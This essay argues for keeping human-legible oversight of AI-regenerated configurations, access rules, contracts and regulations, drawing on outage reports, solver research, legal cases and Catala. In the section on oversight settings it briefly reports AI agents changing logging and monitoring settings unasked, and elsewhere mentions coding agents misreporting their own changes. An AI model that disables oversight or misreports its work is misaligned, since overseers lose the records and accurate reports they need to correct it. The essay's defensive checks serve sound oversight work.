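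Some teams therefore never repair a running server. They correct the template, build a new server from it, move the traffic across and delete the old one, along with any drift it had accumulated. This makes the deletion test routine, since a team that replaces its servers weekly will learn within a week whether it needed something that existed only on the old ones. If the engineer never copied the 4 GB limit into the template, replacement will undo it, just as regeneration undid the hand-patched tax rate. Deleting a server also destroys evidence, so after a failure somebody should save its logs and settings before deleting it.

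Replacement guarantees only that the servers match the template, even if the template is wrong.

### The Cloudflare and Amazon outages

Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019 because of a file that it regenerated every five minutes. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, gives the company's account. The file listed "features," the traits that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a request comes from a person or a bot. A database query produced the list, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network, because bots change their tactics quickly. The failure then took these steps:

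1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing database permissions so that users could see the details of some underlying tables.
2. The query asked for the columns of a table by the table's name, without specifying a database. Until then it had found one copy of the table. Wherever the change had taken effect, it also found the underlying copy, and it listed features more than once.
3. The software that handles traffic had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file contained more than 200. (Prince writes that the rows more than doubled, although 60 would have to more than triple to pass the limit.)
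4. The newer version of that software did not handle the error and crashed, so visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots probably turned away many real visitors.

The engineers were changing the database in stages, so the query, which ran every five minutes, could produce a good file or a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, which made the engineers suspect an attack. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files and put an old one back. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30.

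Nobody had edited the query, but it depended on an unstated assumption about the database that had stopped being true. Nobody could have read the file 288 times a day, but a simple check could have rejected any version that repeated a name or exceeded 200 entries. The software enforced the 200-entry limit only after the file had reached the machines, and it responded by crashing. Prince promises that Cloudflare will now check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks input from users.

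A month earlier, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had an outage in which every generated file may have been correct. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how customers' programs became unable to find the network address of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan of which machines should receive the traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply the plans.

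On October 19, one Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the current one, started to apply it and ran into long delays. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied the latest. The delayed Enactor then overwrote that plan with its own, much older one, because it had checked its plan's age only at the start. The faster Enactor, which was clearing out obsolete plans, deleted the older plan while it was in use. DynamoDB's main address then led to no machines, and no Enactor could apply another plan. Staff had to repair the records by hand, which took until 2:25 the next morning. Other services had trouble until the afternoon, partly because engineers had to work out how to recover an overloaded system that had no established recovery procedure.

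Cloudflare restored its network by replacing a bad new file with an old one, whereas at Amazon an old plan replaced a good new one. Neither "always use the latest version" nor "fall back on the previous one" would have been safe in both cases. Inspecting the contents would have caught Cloudflare's file, but Amazon's Enactor needed to recheck the plan's age when applying it.

Ordinary programs, not AI models, produced both files. The cases show that even a generator that follows fixed rules needs a check before its output takes effect. An AI model would need the same check and could add mistakes of its own. After the automation failed, people also had to find out which version was in force and restore a good one. Deliberate changes carry a similar risk. Cloudflare had another outage, of about 25 minutes, on December 5, 2025, after changing its configuration to protect customers from a newly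 found vulnerability.

### How a solver compares access rules

Access rules are the part of a configuration that determines who may do what. AWS's rules combine in the same way as those in Di Santi's authorization programs, so the system grants a request *x* only if

some allow rule matches *x*, and no deny rule matches *x*.

People therefore cannot check the rules one at a time, because any deny rule may cancel part of any allow rule. Suppose a hospital has three rules for reading laboratory results. (Their structure comes from an example by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*.)

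1. Allow requests from the main network or the clinic network.
2. Allow requests from university staff.
3. Deny requests from the clinic network unless they come from hospital staff.

Let *n* be the network a request comes from and *e* the person's employer. In logic, the old rules grant a request when

*Old* = (*n* = main ∨ *n* = clinic ∨ *e* = university) ∧ ¬(*n* = clinic ∧ *e* ≠ hospital).

An AI agent now tidies the rules. It finds a comment explaining that rule 3 keeps university researchers off the clinic network, and rewrites the rule as "Deny requests from the clinic network by university staff." The new rules are

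*New* = (*n* = main ∨ *n* = clinic ∨ *e* = university) ∧ ¬(*n* = clinic ∧ *e* = university).

A solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, or proves that none exist. To find out whether the edit has given anyone new access, it looks for a request that satisfies

*New* ∧ ¬*Old*.

The allow rules have not changed, so such a request must match the old deny rule but not the new one. That leaves

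*n* = clinic ∧ *e* ≠ hospital ∧ *e* ≠ university.

| Request comes from | Hospital staff | University staff | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | Granted | Granted | Granted |
| Clinic network | Granted | Refused | Refused before, granted now |
| Elsewhere | Refused | Granted | Refused |

The solver might return a visiting supplier on the clinic network as its example. The opposite query, *Old* ∧ ¬*New*, has no solution, so nobody has lost access.

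AWS access rules can refer to any of 10¹² account numbers and 2¹²⁸ internet addresses, too many for a person to check by hand. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, an AWS tool that translates rules into logic and compares them for all possible requests at once. This comparison can be extremely hard in theory because names in the rules may contain wildcards, but Zelkova answered 99% of real questions in under 160 milliseconds. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) traces such checks back two decades, to before Zelkova, and mentions Margrave, which analyzed the effects of changes to access rules. AWS later turned Zelkova's comparison into a service that lets security teams automatically approve changes that meet their standards and inspect the rest more closely, according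 to its *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023).

A check for new access will pass a rule set that refuses every request, which could be dangerous in a hospital, so teams also need to check who has lost access. The first check also misses any flaws carried over from the old rules. In one of the Zelkova examples, the rules let everybody read a course's files, except that students may not read the exam answers. Anyone on the internet who is not a student can therefore read the answers, even though the exception looks protective.

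The solver can also have an incomplete model of the system. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the rules on a folder of photos trust another customer's account as a whole, and that account's own rules let a user called Ace read the folder. AWS grants Ace's request, but a solver that examined only the folder's rules would conclude that Ace had no access, because those rules do not name Ace. Barnett and colleagues therefore modeled how AWS combines all the rules that apply, and tested the model against the real system and its documentation. The tests led AWS to correct the documentation.

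### Reading the answer instead of the rules

The hospital's security officer can judge the change without reading the rewritten rules if she is told that people who belong to neither the hospital nor the university can now read laboratory results from the clinic network. This one-sentence summary would be just as short if the full rule set ran to 800 lines.

Solvers can produce such sentences without a change to compare. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues replaced the question "is this policy correct?", which nobody can answer without knowing what the owner wants, with "who has access?" For the hospital's old rules, their method would give three findings:

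- anyone on the main network
- university staff
- hospital staff on the clinic network

No one outside these groups has access, so an officer who is satisfied with all three can accept the rules. The second finding slightly overstates access, because the rules deny it to university staff on the clinic network. Overstating access is the safer error in a security review, but it would mislead a researcher trying to find out why she cannot open a file.

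But an exact answer isn't always readable. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) give the example of a musician who makes some songs and lyrics public. The formula they derived for the permitted files had more than 4,000 characters. An AI model shortened it to one line, and a program confirmed that the two versions matched for all names up to a set length. Their tool discards a short version that isn't similar enough to the exact one. Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring a perfect match when security matters. This is sensible, because for 27 of 546 AWS rule sets the model's version had almost nothing in common with the exact one.

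They also tested whether the summaries help people. In one task, 41 students and software engineers compared two rule sets that looked different but granted the same access. Using the raw text, 44% correctly answered that nobody had gained access and 39% that nobody had lost it. With the summaries, those figures rose to 95% and 93%. Everyone worked from the raw text first, so practice may explain some of the gain, though probably not most of it.

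Asking an AI model directly was much less reliable. The models that Vatsa and colleagues tested described rule sets fluently, but the reasoning models correctly predicted only 59% to 68% of individual decisions, compared with about 50% for guessing. Those models are now old, and a newer one would surely do better, but the solver's answer is exact and takes a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to rely on a model's prediction.

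The solver can show what the rules do, but not why they exist. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bookstore program in which publishers may view only their own books, except that a publisher called Dante may view one that belongs to William. The exception appears in a comment in the code. A solver could show that Dante has this access, but a reviewer would need a written reason for it to decide whether to remove it.

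### How well AI models write configurations

Shaw had twelve AI model setups write 1,196 infrastructure files, then ran three security scanners on them and on 634 files written by people. Among files of similar size, the models' files had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many warnings per resource, such as a server or folder, as the human-written files. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because 52 of the 100 tasks asked for something insecure, such as an open port. Without those tasks, every setup's files still had at least 2.4 times as many warnings as the human-written ones. The study counted warnings, not break-ins, and three security experts who reviewed a sample of the tasks barely agreed on which ones involved a meaningful security decision.

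The gap was widest, at 4.9 times, in the smallest files, which had a single resource. It was not statistically significant in files with twenty or more. Shaw notes that reviewers are least likely to read a five-line file carefully.

A file can also be valid without being secure. Vargas, Mansilhao and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, had seven models write files for Terraform, a widely used infrastructure tool. When the request did not mention security, almost none of the valid files passed either of two security scanners. When the request listed the scanners' own checks, the best model, Claude Opus 4, passed one scanner 92.5% of the time and the other 23.1%. How secure its files appeared depended heavily on which scanner checked them.

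Configurations written by people are not a high standard either. *TerraProbe* (2026) cites a survey in which 84.5% of Terraform projects gave somebody administrator rights by default.

For access rules, Mostofa and colleagues had AI models write rules for 228 real programs from the code, comments and documentation, without seeing the developers' own rules. The language's official checker accepted at least 99% of the results after automatic repairs, whereas it rejected 41% to 56% of the developers' rules. Whether the AI's rules made the right decisions is less certain. A different model wrote test requests from the same material, and agreement with its answers depended on the language the rules were in:

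| Language | Decisions that agreed with the tests |
|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2–99.6% |
| Cedar | 82.0–86.5% |
| Rego | 76.3–80.2% |

Some disagreements came from errors in the tests, since human reviewers confirmed only 91.5% to 96.9% of the sample they checked. Mostofa and colleagues also warn that the two models may make the same mistakes because they read the same material.

The mistakes often give too many people access. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model that wrote rules in a single attempt got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong and left out the condition in 60% of the rules that depended on ownership. One typical error turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. If the hospital already had correct rules, a solver would catch this by comparing the new rules with them. A first draft has nothing to be compared with, so somebody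 has to read the finding "any nurse" and realize it is too broad.

### Settings that control what people can see

Most configurations can stay unread while they are regenerated, if somebody can read the template or query that produces them, the generator's output is checked before it reaches the machines, and the last good version is still available. If the shop's 30-second limit became 3 seconds, customers would complain within the hour.

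Settings that control oversight are different because a mistake in them may go unnoticed. Suppose a model rewrites the shop's template to save storage and sets the change log's retention period to zero days. The shop keeps running normally and its bills go down. Six months later an auditor asks who altered the tax table, and there is no record. Regenerating the configuration would correct the setting but would not recover the log.

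A useful question about any setting is whether a mistake in it would hide other mistakes or let someone do something that they should not. People should be able to read these settings even when a generator rewrites them daily:

- what the system records, and for how long
- which events alert a person, and whom
- who may do what, including who may change any of these settings

Reviewers should read the values in force as well as the template, because drift or a faulty query can make the two differ without any symptom. This takes little effort, since the period for keeping a log, for example, is one number. Models do make mistakes with such settings. Of the 38,803 warnings in Shaw's study, 2,849 concerned identity and access and 2,149 concerned logging and monitoring, though most fitted no named category.

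The settings that give staff emergency access belong on the list too. During Cloudflare's outage, most customers could not log in to the control panel where they change their settings, because the login page depended on a service that had failed. The AWS outage also kept some customers from signing in or asking for support.

AI agents have already changed oversight settings without anyone asking them to. A solver can test in advance whether the rules permit this by searching for any request to stop or delete a log that the rules would grant to the agent's account. The AWS Security Blog describes a similar check on each proposed change, which fails any policy that would let its holder stop or delete CloudTrail, the AWS audit log. If the solver finds no such request, an auditor knows that the agent cannot switch off the log, even if the rest of the rules are unreadable. That holds only if the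 check covers every rule that applies to the agent, including rules in other accounts.

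## Contracts and public policies

A security officer can approve access rules that she has never read if a solver lists exactly who can get in. The list is reliable because the system that applies the rules gives each one an exact meaning. Contracts and laws have no such system, so when people disagree about what the words mean, a judge reads them and decides.

The wording of a contract or law therefore has an authority that the text of a program usually lacks. Di Santi can throw away a pricing program because its specification outranks it. Suppose the shop has a model draft a supply contract from a page of instructions, and both sides sign it. If the contract turns out to differ from the instructions, the shop can't fall back on them, because the supplier agreed to the contract and never saw the instructions. The argument runs as follows:

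1. People can freely regenerate an artifact only while another text determines what it should contain.
2. Once the parties sign a contract, or a legislature enacts a law, no other text does that.
3. From then on, a newly generated version is only a proposal for a new contract or a new law.

Statutes limit what contracts can do, and constitutions limit statutes, but nobody could work out the agreed price of coffee beans from a statute. The second premise therefore still holds. It also lets people regenerate a draft many times before they sign it.

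### Standard terms that change every year

Standard terms look like an exception because companies replace them regularly. Suppose a shop sells a one-year repair plan for coffee machines. Each December, a model writes the next year's terms from a one-page list of the owner's decisions, including "30 days to report faults." The model words this as "within 30 days of discovering the fault" in the 2026 terms and "within 30 days of the fault appearing" in the 2027 terms.

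A customer's machine starts leaking at the back of a cupboard on November 1, 2026. She discovers the leak on December 5 and reports it on December 20. The 2026 terms cover her because she reported the leak 15 days after discovering it, but the 2027 terms would not, because the leak started 49 days before her report. An employee who handles the claim in January and opens the current terms will wrongly turn her down.

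The shop can regenerate its template every year, but it can't regenerate the agreements it has already made. It must keep every version a customer accepted until nobody can bring a claim under that version, though it can delete unused drafts.

A shop can replace its pricing program with another that gives the same result for every order, but rewording its terms is riskier. Even if the owner thinks the new wording is equivalent, a lawyer can argue that the shop changed the words in order to change the rule. This is a good reason to edit last year's terms instead of generating new ones, since anyone comparing the two versions then has three changed sentences to consider instead of forty.

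### Objective meaning and plain language

Common-law courts interpret a contract by its words rather than by what each party privately had in mind. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Judge Jonathan Mance quotes a British formula that a court must "ascertain the objective meaning of the language which the parties have chosen." The same judgment discusses an English case of 1871, in which a racehorse trainer bought oats from a farmer after the trainer's manager had seen a sample. The trainer wanted old oats, but these were new. The judges held that this mistake did not release him, even if the farmer knew about it. He would be released only if the farmer knew that the trainer thought he was being *promised* old oats.

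Under this approach, a drafting error usually binds whoever made it. If the shop owner wanted the 30 days to run from the day a fault appeared, she must still honor the 2026 terms, and the list she gave the model won't help her.

The European Union's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC on unfair terms in consumer contracts* (1993) requires sellers to draft written terms in "plain, intelligible language." When the meaning of a term is in doubt, the interpretation most favorable to the consumer prevails. If the shop sold its plan in France and the terms allowed "30 days from the fault," the customer with the leak could count the 30 days from when she discovered it. Because the shop would pay for vague terms, it has a reason to read what its model writes.

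The directive makes one exception to the favorable reading, for cases in which a consumer organization asks a court to stop a company from using an unfair term. If the favorable reading applied there too, the shop could use it to defend its vague term, then keep the term and go on refusing customers who did not know they could argue.

Clear wording does not help people who never see it. The European Union says in the directive's preamble that consumers should actually have an opportunity to examine all the terms. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that irrevocably bind consumers to conditions they had no real chance to learn about before agreeing. It also includes terms that let a company change a contract on its own without a valid reason stated in the contract. A company may still reserve the right to change an open-ended contract if it gives reasonable notice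 and lets the customer end the contract.

AI makes it cheap for a company to write a different contract for every customer, which the drafters of the 1993 directive probably did not foresee. The directive would probably still apply, because a term counts as standard if the company drafted it in advance and the consumer could not influence it. But consumer organizations challenge terms "drawn up for general use," and if 10,000 customers had 10,000 wordings, there might be no single term to challenge. Even if each contract were clear, anyone who had to check the whole set might be unable to make sense of it.

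### How amendments pile up

When parties change a long contract, they often sign a short amendment and leave the original as it was. They can then read every page they signed and still get the current terms wrong. Suppose clause 3 of the shop's supply contract sets the price of coffee beans at $10 a kilogram. One amendment replaces that price with $12, and a later one raises the price by 10%. The price is now $13.20, but someone who applied the amendments in the opposite order would get $12, and someone who missed the first would get $11.

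Legislators work the same way. The European Union has amended its directive on unfair terms twice, in 2011 and 2019, and publishes a consolidated version with the changes included. This version is by far the easiest to read, but it carries a notice that it has no legal effect. The authentic texts are the original directive and the two amending ones.

A consolidated copy is therefore a regenerated artifact made from an accumulating one. AI models could usefully write a copy of this kind for every contract a company has signed, and rewrite it whenever the contract is amended, because the copies are not legally binding. The danger is that staff will rely on a copy for years without comparing it with what the company signed.

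### The DAO

Some people have tried to avoid disputes about wording by writing contracts as programs. A smart contract is a program that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The DAO, launched in 2016 on the Ethereum blockchain, was an investment fund built this way. Investors paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and were to vote on how to spend it.

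The fund's website explained its terms in ordinary English but, as Fortune (2016) reported, also stated that no explanation could change or add to the obligations in the code. This is almost the reverse of the European rule, because most investors could read the explanation, which had no force, while only programmers could read the binding text.

The code had a flaw in the order of two steps. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares it to a cash machine that hands over the money before deducting it from the account. For an investor with 100 ether, a withdrawal could go like this:

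1. The contract checks the investor's balance and finds 100 ether.
2. It sends 100 ether to a program that the investor controls.
3. That program immediately requests another withdrawal. The contract has not yet updated the balance, so it finds 100 ether again and sends another 100.
4. The cycle repeats, and the contract deducts the money only when the requests stop.

After *k* rounds, the investor has received 100*k* ether from a balance of 100. In June 2016, an attacker used this flaw to take about $60 million. Deducting the ether from the balance before sending it would have prevented the theft.

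A public letter in the attacker's name described the money as "legitimate and rightful ether," obtained under the terms of the contract. This was a respectable argument under the fund's own rule, which made the code the authoritative text, because the code had allowed every withdrawal. The Ethereum community nevertheless reversed the transfer on July 20, 2016, through a hard fork, a change to the ledger's shared rules. A minority rejected the change and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

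The majority's reaction suggests that people had agreed to let the code override the explanation only because they believed the two matched. When they conflicted, most people wanted the explanation to prevail. The minority had a point too, since a contract that its users can overrule by agreement offers little more certainty than an ordinary one. But publishing the code had not protected the investors. Anyone could read it before paying in, but protecting the $60 million still depended on a reader noticing that two steps were in the wrong order.

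### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore case concerned programs that made contracts with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own trading program did about 98% of the market-making there, which means continually offering to buy and sell so that other traders can find a partner. In April 2017 this happened:

1. On April 13 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its trading program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.
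2. Over the next six days, the exchange's list of open orders ran down.
3. B2C2, another trading firm, used software that set its prices by looking at other traders' orders. When it found too few, the software fell back on a price that its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had entered in advance: 10 bitcoins for one ether. The market price was about 0.04.
4. On April 19 the shortage of orders led the exchange's system to conclude that two customers could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's.

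B2C2 sold 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoins in thirteen trades. The ether was worth about 12 bitcoins at the usual price. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The Singapore Court of Appeal held, by four votes to one, that Quoine had broken its contract.

Quoine's terms of use made a filled order "irreversible." Quoine relied on another clause that let it cancel trades made at an "aberrant value." It had added that clause to a risk statement on its website four weeks earlier, without announcing it. The terms let Quoine change them without notice, but the judges held that users still needed a reasonable way of knowing that the terms had changed, and how. Nobody would expect to find a new term in what looked like a summary of risks.

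Quoine also argued that the trades were a mistake. A court can set a contract aside if one party knew that the other was mistaken about a basic term, but here no person on either side knew that the trades were happening. The majority therefore asked whether the programmer, Boonen, had known at any time from writing the software until the trades took place that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of this. The trial judge had found that he had not. Boonen explained that the software needed a price to keep running, and that he had lowered the figure from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10. The majority added that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would behave, not about any term of the trades.

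Mance dissented. Any human trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and B2C2 did see it, emailing Quoine at 6:15 the next morning under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown." Mance thought a court should be able to undo a contract when both sides recognize a fundamental mistake as soon as they see it, provided nobody else has come to depend on the result.

His position is closer to what most people would call fair. The majority's best answer is that the traders chose a system in which nobody checks a trade before it becomes final, and could have bargained for such a check but did not. That argument is strong against professional traders but would be weaker against a consumer whose AI assistant paid 250 times too much for a coffee machine.

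The DAO's investors had agreed that the code would prevail, but most of them then overruled it. Quoine's customers, by contrast, had agreed to terms in ordinary English, and judges let the code's result stand.

*Quoine* also shows why someone may need to know the reason for a single number in a program. The majority could decide the question of mistake because Boonen could explain where the 10 came from. If an AI model had written the software and chosen the fallback price, there might have been nobody who could explain it. A provenance record could show that the firm had requested a fallback price, but perhaps not why the model set it at 10.

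The majority stressed that both programs were deterministic and did only what their programmers had specified. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers the harder case, in which an AI system can respond differently to the same inputs and no human is involved in the transaction. A programmer's state of mind reveals much less about what such a system will offer or accept. A firm that uses one would be wise to write down the limits it set, such as never selling at more than twice the market price.

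### Published, clear and stable rules

People are bound by laws they never signed, so they depend even more than parties to a contract on being able to find out what the rules require. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made this point in *The Morality of Law* (1964) with a story about a king called Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. Rex keeps one code secret, publishes another so obscure that even lawyers can't understand it, and amends his rules so often that nobody can keep up. Fuller drew eight requirements from these failures. Rules must be general, published, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable. They should normally apply only to future conduct, and officials must apply them as written.

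A rule that is routinely regenerated can satisfy most of these requirements and still fail on stability. Suppose a transport ministry lets a model rewrite the limit on truck drivers' hours every night, using the latest accident figures. Each version is one clear sentence, and the ministry publishes it by midnight. A driver who plans a four-day trip on Monday under an 11-hour limit can't know whether the limit will drop to 10 hours by Wednesday. Two years later, a court hearing an accident case will have to find out which of some 700 versions was in force when the accident happened.

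Governments already have a better way to adapt rules to changing facts, which is to fix the method in law and update only the figures. France, for example, adjusts family benefits every year by a coefficient that tracks inflation. The method stays stable, and people who want to challenge it know what to read.

Modern administrative law often imposes a duty to explain a rule, which Fuller's list does not include. An American agency that wants to make a regulation must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its final decision. In 1983 the US Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a rule that required cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The road safety agency had argued that drivers would detach the automatic belts. The Court replied that this did not justify giving up on airbags too, and that the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

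Courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time and disregard justifications its lawyers think of later. An AI model that can produce a plausible reason for any rule is therefore little use to an agency that had none when it made the decision. Readers of a regulation want to know the reasons for it so that they can change it safely, just as readers of a program want to know why it rounds half cents to even. They also want the reasons because they may be entitled to have the regulation struck down if those reasons are bad.

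### The US Department of Transportation's plan

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini model write regulations. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule, and that a complete draft could be ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea. According to meeting notes, he said, "We don't need the perfect rule on XYZ," and that the department wanted "good enough." A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

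More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration in December. Staff recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He entered a topic, and the model produced something that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, though one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself. The presenter was not much concerned about factual errors, since staff would correct them.

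A 20-minute draft is not objectionable in itself, because a draft binds nobody and can help officials see what they have not yet decided. The more worrying remark was that the preambles of the department's rules are mostly "word salad" that Gemini could supply. An American agency uses a regulation's preamble to set out its evidence, answer the public's comments and give its reasons. Courts examine the preamble to find out whether the agency thought about the problem, although it is often tedious and much of it may well be padding.

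Officials who only proofread a preamble may find it hard to defend. They can check its grammar and citations, but they can't honestly say they weighed an alternative if they first read the argument against it in Gemini's draft. The department also had fewer people to check drafts. ProPublica found that it had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. A week after ProPublica's report, Ascher (2026) observed in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that legal and policy experts usually do the work that officials hoped to hand over.

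The public's right to comment also limits an agency's freedom to regenerate a rule before it takes effect. People spend weeks responding to the published proposal, and if a model then writes the final rule afresh, their comments may concern clauses that no longer exist. American courts require a final rule to follow logically from the proposal, so an agency that changes too much has to start again. Publication therefore fixes part of the text well before enactment. Contracts have a similar stage, when one side has sent its offer and the other is considering it.

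Concern about the use of AI in rulemaking grew during the year and spread beyond this department. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that by July critics feared agencies' decisions would become harder to explain and defend. In August, former federal officials warned that courts might overturn government actions associated with AI, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2026). A court would probably not reject a rule just because a model wrote the text, but it could well reject one if the agency had no reasons of its own for it.

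### Laws translated into code

Governments already depend on programs to apply many of their laws. The French tax code has about 3,500 pages, according to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), and the tax authority must use them to calculate what each taxpayer owes. Since 1990 it has done this in its own programming language, M. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) reports that the code includes 80,000 lines of M and 6,000 lines of hand-written C, and that only a handful of experts can audit it. Nearly all taxpayers are therefore unable to read the code that calculates their taxes, even though the law is public.

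Laws are hard to translate partly because of their structure. A statute usually states a general rule first and adds the exceptions later, sometimes pages later. Section 121 of the US tax code, which deals with profits from selling a home, is one example. Suppose a married couple make a profit of $400,000, and one of them had used the same tax exemption 18 months earlier when selling a previous home. Assume that they meet all the other conditions. The taxable amount depends on how far somebody reads:

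| Rule that the reader has reached | Taxable profit |
|---|---|
| Profit from selling a main home is exempt | $0 |
| The exemption has a limit of $250,000 | $150,000 |
| For couples who file jointly, the limit is $500,000 | $0 |
| But nobody may use the exemption twice in two years, so only one spouse's $250,000 counts | $150,000 |

Catala is a programming language that follows this pattern. A programmer writes the general rule, attaches each exception to it, and places every piece of code beside the paragraph of law it translates. A lawyer can then check the code against the law.

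Merigoux and colleagues used Catala to translate the rules for French family benefits, which come from 27 articles of the social security code and several executive orders. They compared their program's results with those of the state's online benefits simulator and found no differences. But the simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so they also read its public source code, where they found an error that comparing results had missed. The code applied an income cap to families with one child in France's overseas territories, who are exempt from it. The simulator's maintainers corrected the error after the researchers told them.

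The statute rightly prevailed in that case, and the maintainers changed the code to fit it. But in practice, a program's answer stands until somebody challenges it, and few people who receive a wrong payment can tell that it is wrong. Merigoux and colleagues describe the French army's payroll system, which had to handle 174 bonuses and supplements. After three attempts to modernize the system, some families received pay of three cents, and others learned years later that they owed the state enormous sums.

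Part of the trouble arises in translating the statute into a program. In the French administrations that Merigoux and colleagues studied, lawyers turn the law into a detailed specification in ordinary French, and programmers write code from that, often without consulting the law. The programmers spend hours on the phone asking the lawyers what the specification means. A model could replace the programmers and might translate a specification faster and more accurately, but it would also reproduce the lawyers' mistakes in the code.

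When parliament amends a law, an agency can regenerate the program that applies it, provided that the agency checks the result and keeps the records of past payments. But whoever translates the statute into code makes decisions that the statute does not contain. The programming language Catala, for example, measures lengths of time in days, so somebody has to decide whether "two years" means 730 days or 731 when a leap day falls within the period. A home seller who moves out one day too soon may lose the whole tax exemption. Officials and taxpayers therefore need another legible text that records such decisions.

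Lawyers can miss errors even when law and code are placed side by side. Merigoux and colleagues showed part of the Section 121 program to 18 French law students who had never programmed, after reversing one comparison so that "at most" became "at least." After a short briefing and a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of them had spotted the error. The other five were prepared to certify a program that was wrong. Merigoux and colleagues find the result very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, which may be fair for beginners working with a foreign statute, but an agency would still want test cases whose answers lawyers had worked out by hand.

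### Company policies and their summaries

Internal policies bind fewer people than laws, but the same principle applies to them. Employees, the managers who apply the rules and anyone who hears an appeal must all be able to read them. A policy that can lead to someone losing their job needs a fixed text, a date and a record of earlier versions, but one that only restates the company's access rules can be regenerated from those rules.

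Companies increasingly offer an AI-written summary along with the full policy. Suppose a summary states that the company refunds meals up to $50 a day on business trips, but the full policy also requires itemized receipts within 30 days. An employee who relies on the summary and files a claim six weeks after a four-day trip will lose up to $200. The summary contained no false statement, but it left out the deadline. Omissions like this are harder to notice than the false statements that coding agents sometimes make about their own changes.

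Quoine made the opposite mistake by placing a binding term in what looked like a summary. In either case, readers could not tell which text was binding. A company can solve this by stating that the full policy prevails and linking each line of the summary to the clause it summarizes. It could also promise not to penalize anyone who followed the summary in good faith, which would give it a strong reason to keep the summary accurate.

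### If hardly anyone reads the terms

Most people never read the contracts they accept. In a 2014 study of online software shops, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the license agreement. Few people read statutes either, so keeping such texts legible may seem pointless.

But a few readers can protect everyone else. Suppose an unfair term costs each of 10,000 customers $8. No customer would sensibly pay a lawyer $300 to find it, but a consumer organization that spends $300 could save them $80,000 in total. The families overseas benefited from the simulator's correction without having to read its code. Judges, advisers, journalists and rival companies also read on other people's behalf. This protection depends on many people sharing the same text, so a separate wording for every customer would badly damage it.

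AI assistants might soon read every contract for everyone, and they could be very good at spotting unusual terms. Customers would then have less need to read the terms before they buy. Contracts would still need to be legible to humans, because the customer's assistant and the company's may interpret a clause differently, and somebody with authority over both sides then has to read the clause and decide.

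The argument from expert readers supports only texts that experts can read, so it does not explain why the European Union requires language that consumers can understand. A better reason for that rule is that people consult their contracts when something goes wrong. The customer with the leaking coffee machine probably ignored the terms when she bought the repair plan, but on December 5 she needs to know how long she has to report the fault, and she should be able to find out without hiring anyone.

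## Which oversight duties follow

The customer with the leaking machine must be able to read her repair terms, but she doesn't need to be able to read the program that calculated the price of her plan, even if a model wrote both. Whether a text must be legible depends on what people use it for and what they can do if it is wrong. A team can decide by asking five questions.

### Five questions, in order

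1. Which text records the decisions? People must be able to read that text, whether it is the artifact itself or the specification behind it.
2. Will the next change start from this text? If so, whoever makes the change needs to understand the text and the reasons for it.
3. Does its wording bind anyone? If so, those people must be able to read it, and the team must keep every version that still applies to somebody.
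4. Can people state its important failures in advance and check for them? If not, somebody competent has to read the artifact, or a faithful translation of it, before it takes effect.
5. Can people withdraw it quickly? If not, they have to find its mistakes before release, which takes more checking and more reading.

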